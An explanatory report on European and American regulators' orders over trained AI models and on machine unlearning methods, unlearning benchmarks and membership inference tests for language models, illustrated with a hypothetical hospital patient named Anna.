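Europe's best-known sanction over a trained model did not require changes to the model itself. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after a bug in ChatGPT in March 2023 (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then lifted the ban on conditions twelve days later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with real improvements, since within weeks OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to opt out of training.

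In its final decision in November 2024, the Garante found, among other breaches, that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began training them. It fined the company 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The decision did not require OpenAI to change any model's weights.

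On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision because the wrong authority had taken it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that processes data across several EU countries answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante had sent the continuing breaches to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by then. The court held that an authority's power depends on where the company is established when the authority takes its final decision, because otherwise the authority would have to settle what kind of breach had occurred before it knew whether it could investigate. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken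 the law.

The court's rule is simple to apply, and other authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, objects that if the Irish authority has no power over what OpenAI did before it had an establishment in Ireland, nobody may be able to punish those acts. The Chinese company DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, and about a dozen authorities are investigating it separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an office in one member state a month before a fine was due and stop all the other cases. The article says the CJEU may have to decide the question.

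### Grok and Meta

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has concentrated on getting companies to stop training on disputed data. In August 2024 it asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X, which was using European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. The DPC said this was the first time it had used this power as the lead authority for the whole EU (Data Protection Commission, 2024). It also said X had refused to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok (Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian".

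X did not introduce extra safeguards until months after it began processing the posts, and then not for all users at once. On the day of the application, the judge noted that X seemed to be using the data collected in the meantime to train Grok. X gave an undertaking to suspend the processing. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) says the undertaking covered posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made the undertaking permanent, promising to delete the data and not process them, and its lawyer told the court that it had already deleted them. The DPC then agreed to end the case, and the judge made no further order.

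The undertaking, as the Irish Times reports it, does not mention the weights. If X trained a version of Grok on the posts during those three months, deleting the posts would not have removed what the model had learned. The DPC could perhaps have argued that running such a model meant continuing to process the data, but this depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The DPC put that question to the EDPB on the day the case ended. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X's training of Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent. That inquiry could still lead to an order about the models themselves.

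Meta paused its plans to train on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in June 2024 at the DPC's request. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, filters on the model's outputs and measures to remove identifying details from the data. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, given the safeguards and users' right to object.

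The Cologne decision settled only whether to stop Meta immediately, and another court may still find the training unlawful. By then, Meta would have a trained model, and the court would have to consider proportionality, a question that an injunction would have avoided.

### Private messages and AI agents

The DPC's latest intervention came early enough to prevent some of the training. AI agents can now read a person's email and messages to answer them or make appointments. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training models on information its agent had gathered about other people, and that X confirmed it had suspended the training.

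On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that the problem was wider. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. They have now committed to the DPC not to do so. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and will take further action if necessary. Several companies have also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records, but the DPC is still negotiating on this point.

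The people at greatest risk may never have used an agent. If Anna emails her brother about her treatment and he has connected an agent to his inbox, the agent can read what she wrote. She can't opt out without an account, and she probably doesn't know the agent exists. A commitment that covers everyone's messages protects her even if she does nothing.

Still, these are promises made to a regulator. The DPC has not named the companies or described how it will check what they train on. Its statement also does not cover what should happen to any model already trained on private messages.

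### Which orders reached the weights

| Case | Existing models | Future use of data | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Destroy | | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Destroy | Consent needed for face recognition | None |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Destroy, with sworn statement | Parental consent needed | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Destroy those derived from its data | Face recognition banned for five years | None |
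| X (Grok), 2024 | No order | Promise not to use certain posts | None |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2024 | No order | | €15 million, annulled |
| Alipay, 2025 | Destroy | | None; Kakao Pay and Apple fined |
| Meta in Cologne, 2025 | No order | Injunction refused | None |
| OkCupid, 2026 | No order; Clarifai reports deletion | No more false statements about data use | None |
| Irish commitments, 2026 | No order | No training on private messages | None |

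No regulator or court in these cases required selective unlearning, which would mean keeping a model while removing particular people's data from it. The models that regulators ordered destroyed mostly had a narrow task, such as recognising faces or predicting whether a payment would fail, and data from the people concerned were central to building them. The two European chatbot cases involved much larger models with far more varied training data, and neither led to an order about the weights.

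Legal differences explain some of this. American companies often accept deletion in a settlement, so no court has to decide whether it is proportionate. The DPC prefers to use the voluntary procedure described earlier to intervene before a product is released, when there is often no model to destroy. That is sensible, but it gives little guidance on what the DPC would do if a company ignored its advice and finished training.

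### Is it fair to destroy the model?

Lee thinks regulators have become too willing to order model deletion. A modern AI system often combines parts from several companies, and one model may support many unrelated products. Deleting that model can therefore hurt businesses and users who did nothing wrong, while the company that broke the law loses very little.

When one company shares data improperly, another may lose the models trained on it, as happened in the OkCupid and Alipay cases. OkCupid broke its promise to its users, but Clarifai gave up its models, even though the FTC had not accused it of anything. Clarifai was not blameless, since it had asked for the photos, but customers who had built products on its models might have been. In Korea, Kakao Pay sent the data without consent and Alipay lost the model. The PIPC avoided an unfair result by also fining Kakao Pay and Apple.

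Lee distinguishes deleting a model because its data was collected unlawfully, as with Everalbum, from deleting one because it does harm in use. The first rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and the second on the reasoning behind recalling a dangerous product. In either case, deletion can go further than its justification requires. If a face recognition system misidentifies shoppers, retraining it on better data or restricting its use may protect them just as well. If WW had asked parents for consent, some would have agreed and it could have built a model lawfully, so destroying the model may leave WW worse off than if it had obeyed the law.

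The main argument for deleting trained models is that, after training, a company can give up the recordings or photos without losing anything of value. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then acting head of the FTC, argued in 2021 that companies should have to give up both unlawfully obtained data and what they had made from it. This argument is particularly strong for purpose limitation. If an insurer trains a pricing model on data from psychiatric patients who would not have agreed to that use, its entire advantage comes from the breach.

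Deletion does not recover past profits. If a company earns 10 million euros a year from a model that stays useful for seven years, it loses 60 million if a regulator has the model destroyed after one year. If the investigation takes six years, the company loses only 10 million and keeps the 60 million it has already earned. Clarifai deleted its models about twelve years after it received the photos, when the models may have been worth very little. A slow regulator would also need to impose a fine based on what the company had earned.

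Whether deletion is proportionate also depends on how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Alipay built its scoring model on Kakao Pay's customer data, so it had a weak claim to keep any of the model. If a developer trained a general-purpose model on billions of web pages and wrongly included one forum post about Anna, destroying the whole model would greatly harm its users and benefit Anna little more than removing the post's influence would.

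For cases in between, an authority could order the company to retrain the model without the unlawful data by a set deadline and then withdraw the old one. The company would keep only what it could have built lawfully, and its customers would get a replacement. Where retraining costs too much, an authority could accept a cheaper form of unlearning, but only if it could reliably check whether the data's influence was gone.

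## How can training data be removed from a model?

The surest way to remove Anna's data from the depression model is to retrain it without her recording. Other methods are meant to achieve the same result with less computation, so computer scientists judge them against retraining.

### A definition of unlearning

Training starts from random weights and shuffles the recordings, so two runs on the same patients end with different weights, and there is no single retrained model for an unlearned one to match. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions of models. If D is the full dataset, x is Anna's record and A is the training procedure, then A(D \ x), where the backslash means "without", is a random draw from the models that training without Anna could produce. An unlearning procedure M takes the trained model A(D) and returns a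 new one. Unlearning is exact if the models M returns have the same distribution as A(D \ x).

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small, measured difference:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

P stands for probability, and T is any set of possible models, for example all those that give Anna a high depression score. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ. If ε is 0, they are equal and unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, they differ by at most about 11%. At ε = 1, which Guo and colleagues use in several experiments, one can be up to 2.7 times the other. Suppose someone who sees the model starts out thinking it equally likely that the hospital removed Anna and that she was never in the data. At ε = 1, the model can move that person from 50% to at most 73%. A looser version,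 with a second number δ (delta), adds a small allowance to each side:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Roughly, δ is the chance that the ε limit fails, and Guo and colleagues set it to one in ten thousand.

Both definitions describe a procedure, so nobody can confirm that a model meets them by inspecting its weights alone. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that different datasets can produce the same weights, and that training twice on the same data can produce different ones. They treat the algorithm itself as the evidence of unlearning, provided the developer has implemented it correctly.

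It is also not enough for the weights to be close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model, and their example applies to the hospital too.

Suppose one weight belongs to a rare symptom that only Anna had. If the weights start at zero, training without her data leaves that weight at exactly zero. An unlearning step that cuts it from 0.8 to 0.01 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.01 can tell that somebody with the symptom was in the data.

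### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known method of exact unlearning, SISA, which stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The hospital would have to set it up before training. With a thousand patients, it might work like this:

1. The hospital divides the patients at random into 20 shards of 50.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
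3. It divides each shard into five slices of ten patients. It trains on the first slice, saves the weights as a checkpoint, adds the second slice, trains further, saves again, and so on.
4. To score a voice, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.

Suppose Anna's recording is in the fourth slice of shard 7. The hospital loads the checkpoint it saved after the third slice of that shard, then repeats the rest of that model's training without her recording. The other 19 models weren't trained on it, so they stay as they are. The hospital retrains on one shard at most, which is 5% of the data. With five slices, the checkpoints save about a quarter of the shard's training time on average. Adding more slices helps little, because the average saving can't exceed a third.

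The advantage shrinks quickly when many people ask for removal at once. If 20 patients chosen at random withdraw in the same month, each shard has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of containing none of them. On average the requests affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) = 12.8 shards, so the hospital has to retrain nearly two thirds of the system. With 60 requests it would be 19 shards out of 20. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears once a batch contains more than about three requests per shard. They expected on the order of one request per million records. At that rate, a developer with a billion records would receive a thousand requests, and would need well over 300 shards to gain anything from handling them as one batch.

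If a developer can predict who will ask for their data to be removed, it can put those people's data in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the model less fair, for instance if a group that the model treats badly is more likely to make these requests.

More shards also mean less data for each model. With 20 shards of 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, classifying shopping records and reading house numbers. Unlearning was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on the shopping data, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 requests on the house numbers. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, the same set-up was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 requests and lost 19 points. Starting each model from one already trained on public data reduced the loss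 considerably. The loss was about four points in a test with ten shards and a hundred image categories.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee holds only if people's requests don't depend on the published model. Anna's request did, because she asked for erasure over what the chatbot said about her. Requests like hers can reflect how the software happened to divide the data, whereas retraining from scratch would divide the data again. The paper describes a modified version of SISA that covers such requests too.

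SISA is poorly suited to large language models. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that the majority vote was designed for classification. To generate synthetic data, its researchers had each model produce some of the records and then pooled them, but pooling 20 chatbots' replies would not produce a single answer. A developer could average the models' probabilities for every next token, but would have to run 20 models for each reply, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the text. Information about one person may also be spread across many web pages, and so across many shards. Other designs that keep data in separable parts of a model avoid some of these problems.

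### Correcting the weights directly

Certified removal, the method of Guo and colleagues, changes the existing weights in one calculated step. Take the two records from the earlier example, 10 and 2, and let training choose the single weight w with the smallest total squared error, (w − 10)² + (w − 2)². That is their average, 6. At this point the slopes of the two errors cancel out. The slope for the first record is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, and for the second it is +8. If the first person withdraws, only the second slope remains, and the weight has to move until that slope is zero too. The right distance depends on how sharply the remaining error curves, which is 2 here:

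new weight = 6 + (−8) / 2 = 2

Training on the second record alone would give exactly the same result. Mathematicians call this update a Newton step. For a model with many weights, the formula for the new weights is w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ, where w* is the trained weights, Δ is the removed record's slope and H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature in every pair of directions.

The step is exact because squared error forms a perfect parabola. Most other error measures don't, so the step lands slightly off target, and the remaining slope may reveal something about the removed record. Guo and colleagues hide this slope by adding a random term to the error before training. The term tilts the whole curve in a direction nobody else knows, so an observer can't distinguish the remaining slope from the tilt. Each removal counts toward a fixed limit, and when the limit is reached, the developer has to retrain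 from scratch.

Guo and colleagues tested this method on a classifier that sorts photographs by type of scene. Accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% let them remove more than 10,000 images before having to retrain. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Unusual examples were the hardest to remove. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones had changed the model most. This is a problem for patients with rare conditions, who may have the most reason to request removal.

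The proof requires a convex error, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Retraining without Anna then leads to a known place close to the old one, and Guo and colleagues can calculate how far the Newton step misses it. The error of a deep neural network has many valleys, so retraining might end in a different one, and a step calculated from the slope and curvature at the old position is not guaranteed to land near it. The Hessian is also a problem because it would have 64 quintillion entries for a language model with 8 billion weights.

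Removing data can be difficult even with simpler models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when a model has many parameters relative to its data, removing even a single record with one Newton step requires adding so much noise that it damages the rest of the model. Using two steps requires far less noise.

The convexity condition has a practical workaround. In the photograph experiment, a large network trained on other images turned each picture into a list of features, and only a simple linear classifier learned from the data that people could withdraw. The hospital could likewise train a small classifier on features from a public speech model. It could then remove patients' data from the classifier with a guarantee, as long as the speech model was not trained on any of their recordings.

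### Approximate methods for language models

For large language models, researchers mostly use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights without such a proof. The developer starts with a forget set, which contains the data to be unlearned. Usually the developer also uses a retain set, which contains some of the remaining data, on which the model should keep performing well.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. It adds the multiple of the slope that ordinary training would subtract, so that the error on the forget set grows:

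new weight = old weight + η × slope of the error on the forget set

The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text. It has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model briefly resembles a retrained one but soon produces gibberish. Gradient ascent keeps changing the weights almost as strongly after the model has stopped producing the text, and the model needs the same weights for everything else. Many developers therefore combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, which is called gradient difference.

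**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues devised, weakens the push as it takes effect. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the text, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Suppose Anna's diagnosis appears in an answer of 20 tokens, and each token has become a third as likely as before. With β at 0.1, the push is then a fifth as strong as at the start. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than with gradient ascent. Their method was the first to give reasonable results when unlearning half of a test dataset.

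*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent. A variant of NPO called SimNPO does not use the original model's probabilities and adjusts for the length of the answer.

Other methods train the model to answer questions about Anna with "I don't know" or with plausible but invented facts. Inventing a different illness for her would probably not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

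**Changing internal representations** means altering the numbers a model calculates between reading a text and answering. The best-known method, RMU, trains the model so that text from the forget set produces a fixed random pattern in these numbers, while text from the retain set produces the same numbers as before. The typical side effect is damage to other abilities. The random pattern is also an odd target, because a model that had never encountered Anna would treat her name like any other unfamiliar name.

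**Editing single facts** means finding the layers or neurons most involved in a particular answer and changing only those, so that the model completes "Anna was treated for" with a different word and its other answers change as little as possible. Editing is better suited to correcting a fact than to erasing it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe in *TOFU* that researchers developed editing to understand and control models rather than to protect privacy, and that sensitive information can survive it. They also warn that a method may change only the answers to questions close to the one it targeted. An edited chatbot might no longer name Anna's illness when asked directly, but still list her among the hospital's patients with depression.

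Most of these methods need the text they are meant to remove, so the hospital should keep Anna's transcript until the model has unlearned it.

### Leaving the weights alone

With output suppression, the developer adds filters or instructions around the model. A program can check each question for Anna's name before the model receives it, a hidden instruction can tell the model not to discuss her, and another program can check the answer before the user sees it. This takes minutes to set up and doesn't harm the model's other abilities. But *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as impractical once many requests accumulate, and Maini and colleagues say unlearning through instructions gives no real privacy.

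A more elaborate form adjusts the probabilities of the next token. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the Who's Harry Potter method, which compares the original model with a copy trained further on the forget set. If the original gives "depression" a probability of 0.6 after "Anna was treated for" and the copy gives it 0.9, the difference indicates that the word comes from the forget set. The method subtracts a multiple of this difference from the original probability, perhaps leaving 0.3. The hospital would have to run a second model that had memorised Anna's diagnosis better than the first to keep it out of the answers.

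### How researchers score unlearning

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, uses 200 fictitious authors, so no model can have read about them before. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. TOFU gives two main scores.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model still answers questions about the other fictitious authors, real authors and the world in general. A single very low score greatly lowers a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.8 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

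Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. For each question about a forgotten author, researchers calculate the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. The score is the p-value of a statistical test for whether these ratios are distributed differently in the two models, so a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when unlearning two authors. With more authors, some did, but the models became unusable, with one ending an answer with "running running running".

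A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference. With two authors, the test uses just 40 questions, so it could miss a real difference.

MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it can answer questions about it, whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, and how well the model handles the retain set. It also tests larger forget sets and repeated requests. These are some of its results for news articles:

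| | Verbatim text | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

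The target in each column is the retrained model's score. This isn't zero for text and knowledge, because even a model that was never trained on an article will predict some of its words correctly. Large negative values for privacy leakage mean that the articles are still familiar to the model. Large positive values mean that the articles are less predictable to the model than text it was never trained on, which also reveals that they were once in its training data. Gradient ascent came closest to zero on privacy, but its model could no longer answer anything. Adding the retain set preserved at least half of the utility but made the privacy score much worse.

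A developer can't calculate forget quality or MUSE's privacy score without a retrained model to compare with. Researchers can train one because their test models are small. A company that had one would use it instead of the unlearned model.

### Recent comparisons

Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods the same number of attempts to find good settings, and compared them on TOFU. All scores run from 0 to 1:

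| | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" training (preference version) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

SimNPO did best. The model kept all of its utility and forgot almost exactly as much as a retrained model, though SimNPO's privacy score was well short of the ideal. RMU came close overall but reduced the model's utility by two fifths. Gradient difference made the model forget far too much.

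But the overall score is a questionable guide. Retraining is by definition the perfect result, yet it scores only 0.58, because a model can get a higher forgetting score by knowing less than one that never saw the data. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. The low privacy scores may also be partly due to the set-up, since they chose each method's settings without using the privacy tests, which a real developer couldn't use either.

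They also tested the measurements by training 30 models on the facts in question and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checking how well each measurement separated the two groups. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A slightly altered form of TOFU's ratio of wrong to right answers scored 0.95. Counting the words that a model's answer shares with the correct one scored 0.79, because a model can match much of a sentence without having learned the fact in it.

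Newer papers report better results. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) changes the weights only in directions that have little effect on how the model handles other data. Its method achieved higher forget quality than competing methods when unlearning 1% and 5% of TOFU. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared seven methods on three families of models. Only UNLEARN passed TOFU's forgetting test while keeping utility close to the original model's. The comparison draws on work by Lizzo and Heck, who also developed UNLEARN, so a test by other researchers would be more convincing.

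Unlearning methods are hard to compare when one causes more forgetting and another preserves more of the model's utility. *SAUL* (2026) therefore adjusts all methods to a similar level of forgetting before comparing the models' remaining utility.

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and the models had learned the facts in a short final round of training. The hospital's chatbot, fine-tuned on interviews, is quite similar. A general-purpose model that learned Anna's diagnosis from a forum during its main training is a harder case because someone must first find everything about her that belongs in the forget set, whereas TOFU comes with that set.

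### Requests that keep coming

Benchmarks usually test a single removal, but people ask for erasure at different times. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask 31 days apart. With a one-month deadline, the developer can't wait for the second request, so it has to unlearn the first person's data and then unlearn the second person's from the changed model.

In a test that divided a larger set of news articles into four parts and unlearned them one after another, the model's utility tended to fall significantly with each request. Unlearning more articles at once also reduced utility, so handling a month's requests together does not fully solve the problem.

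*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) adds a projection to three unlearning methods, gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The projection is meant to remove the part of each update that would disturb what the model should keep. In a test with five successive removal requests on a model with a billion parameters, the methods preserved utility better with the projection than without it. Five requests is still very few for a company with millions of people in its training data.

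The hospital could also return to the original chatbot each time and, in a single run, unlearn the transcripts of everyone who has asked so far, so that damage from earlier runs would not build up. But the forget set would grow with every request, and the hospital would have to keep the withdrawn transcripts and the original chatbot, with everyone's data still in it, for as long as new requests might arrive.

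## Can membership inference show whose data a model was trained on?

Anna might use membership inference to find out whether a company trained on her forum post, and the hospital might use it to check whether unlearning her transcript has worked.

To test whether a developer trained a model on a particular record, the tester needs a copy of the record and some access to the model. Training reduces a model's error on the training data, so the simplest test measures the error on the record and classifies the record as training data if the error is below a fixed threshold. But the error can also be low because the record is easy. If a patient speaks very slowly, a good model may give her the correct diagnosis with near certainty even if it wasn't trained on her recording.

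### The likelihood ratio attack

A better test compares the model's error on a record with what one would expect for that particular record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call their version the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. To test for Anna's recording in the depression model, it works like this:

1. The tester collects recordings similar to the hospital's and trains many reference models (also called shadow models), half of them with Anna's recording and half without it.
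2. For each reference model, the tester notes the probability p that it gives to Anna's correct diagnosis, and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas φ roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The tester fits one normal distribution to the values from the models trained with Anna and another to the values from the models trained without her.
4. The tester calculates φ for the hospital's model and compares how likely that value is under each distribution:

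Λ = likelihood of φ if trained with Anna / likelihood of φ if trained without Anna

Suppose φ averages 4 (a probability of about 98%) in the models trained with Anna's recording and 1 (about 73%) in the others. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives Anna's diagnosis a probability of 97%, so φ is about 3.5. That value is about 20 times (e³) as likely if the hospital trained with her recording. For the patient who speaks very slowly, both groups of reference models might average 3.5, and the same 97% would then be no evidence.

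By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, the best possible test at a given rate of false alarms sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the whole model to a single number and assumes that number is normally distributed.

Training the reference models takes most of the computation. Carlini and colleagues trained up to 256 of them for each dataset and arranged the training sets so that every record was in exactly half. They could then use the same models to test every record. They also describe a version that needs less computation, which uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's value would be among theirs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full version.

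A developer can roughly gauge the risk without any reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on the training data. The hospital could calculate this ratio in minutes, but it is an average over all patients, so it could look harmless even if a few of them were easy to identify.

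### Why average accuracy is misleading

Carlini and colleagues show how average accuracy can mislead by comparing two hypothetical tests. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first reliably reveals whether those 0.1% of users were in the training data.

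The simple threshold on the error has a similar weakness. On a network trained to classify small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, the threshold was right about 60% of the time when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. A photograph with a very high error, however, was almost certainly not in the training data.

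Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members that a test correctly flags (the true positive rate) together with the share of non-members that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on a harder collection with a hundred categories, while the simple threshold flagged none on either.

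The false positive rate has to be very low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an inspector has 100,000 recordings from a clinic's archive and suspects that a company trained a model on 1% of them. A test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only about half of its positive results would be correct. If half of the 100,000 recordings were members, as in a typical experiment, the same test would flag 5,000 members and 50 non-members, and 99% of its positive results would be correct.

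The inspector could set a stricter threshold. On CIFAR-10, LiRA still identified 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.001%. At those rates, it would flag 22 members and about one non-member in the archive, so the inspector could rely on nearly every positive result but would miss almost all of the recordings the company had used.

In either case, a negative result is weak evidence that a recording was not used. The first test would leave 99,801 recordings unflagged, including 900 that were in the training data. If a patient's recording is not flagged, the probability that the company used it falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

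### Results for language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) applies five tests, all needing fairly little compute, to models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' developers had published the training data, a large collection of text called the Pile, so the researchers knew which texts were in it ("members") and which were not. The paper mainly reports AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

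No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub, where the best score was about 0.72. Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to how developers train large language models. They use enormous amounts of text and usually go through it only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Scores rose when the researchers tested models that had gone through their data several times.

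The other explanation is that it is often unclear what counts as a non-member. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data still appeared somewhere in that data. For biomedical papers, the figure was 41%.

Tests can also miss personal data that a model was trained on, which matters more for data protection. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of a training text, the tests classified the altered copy as a non-member, often more firmly than they did real non-members. If Anna retypes her forum post from memory and tests that version, the result may be negative even though the company trained on the original. The test checks for a particular text, whereas the GDPR protects information about her in any wording.

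Some other researchers had reported much better results, but in many of their experiments, members could be told apart from non-members without using the model. The widely used WikiMIA benchmark took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so any article that mentions the COVID-19 pandemic must be a non-member. Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier that only counted the words in each article and had no access to any language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark.

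Removing near-duplicates can introduce a similar flaw. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data, which made the remaining non-members slightly unusual. Wang and colleagues cite a later study in which a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these datasets.

Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the text used before and after a given step has the same mix of topics and dates. For a copy of the model saved at that step, the earlier text can serve as members and the later text as non-members. They applied this to models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data. Classifiers without access to the models scored between 0.49 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from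 guessing.

Six published attacks did no better, with scores from 0.487 to 0.513. The margin of error was about 0.025, so the experiment could have missed a very weak effect, but nothing in these results would help Anna. The experiment left out LiRA because training its reference models would have cost too much.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether earlier tests had failed because they were weak or because language models are inherently hard to test. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million documents each, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

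Both seem to be true. When each model was trained for a single pass on an amount of data suited to its size, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and its AUC on the largest model was only 0.553. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the result by 0.2%, so more computing power would probably not have helped much.

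LiRA was often wrong even about the documents it ranked as most likely to be members. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 713 were members. Picking documents at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were members. For many documents, LiRA's answer could also change if the researchers trained the model again with the data in a different order.

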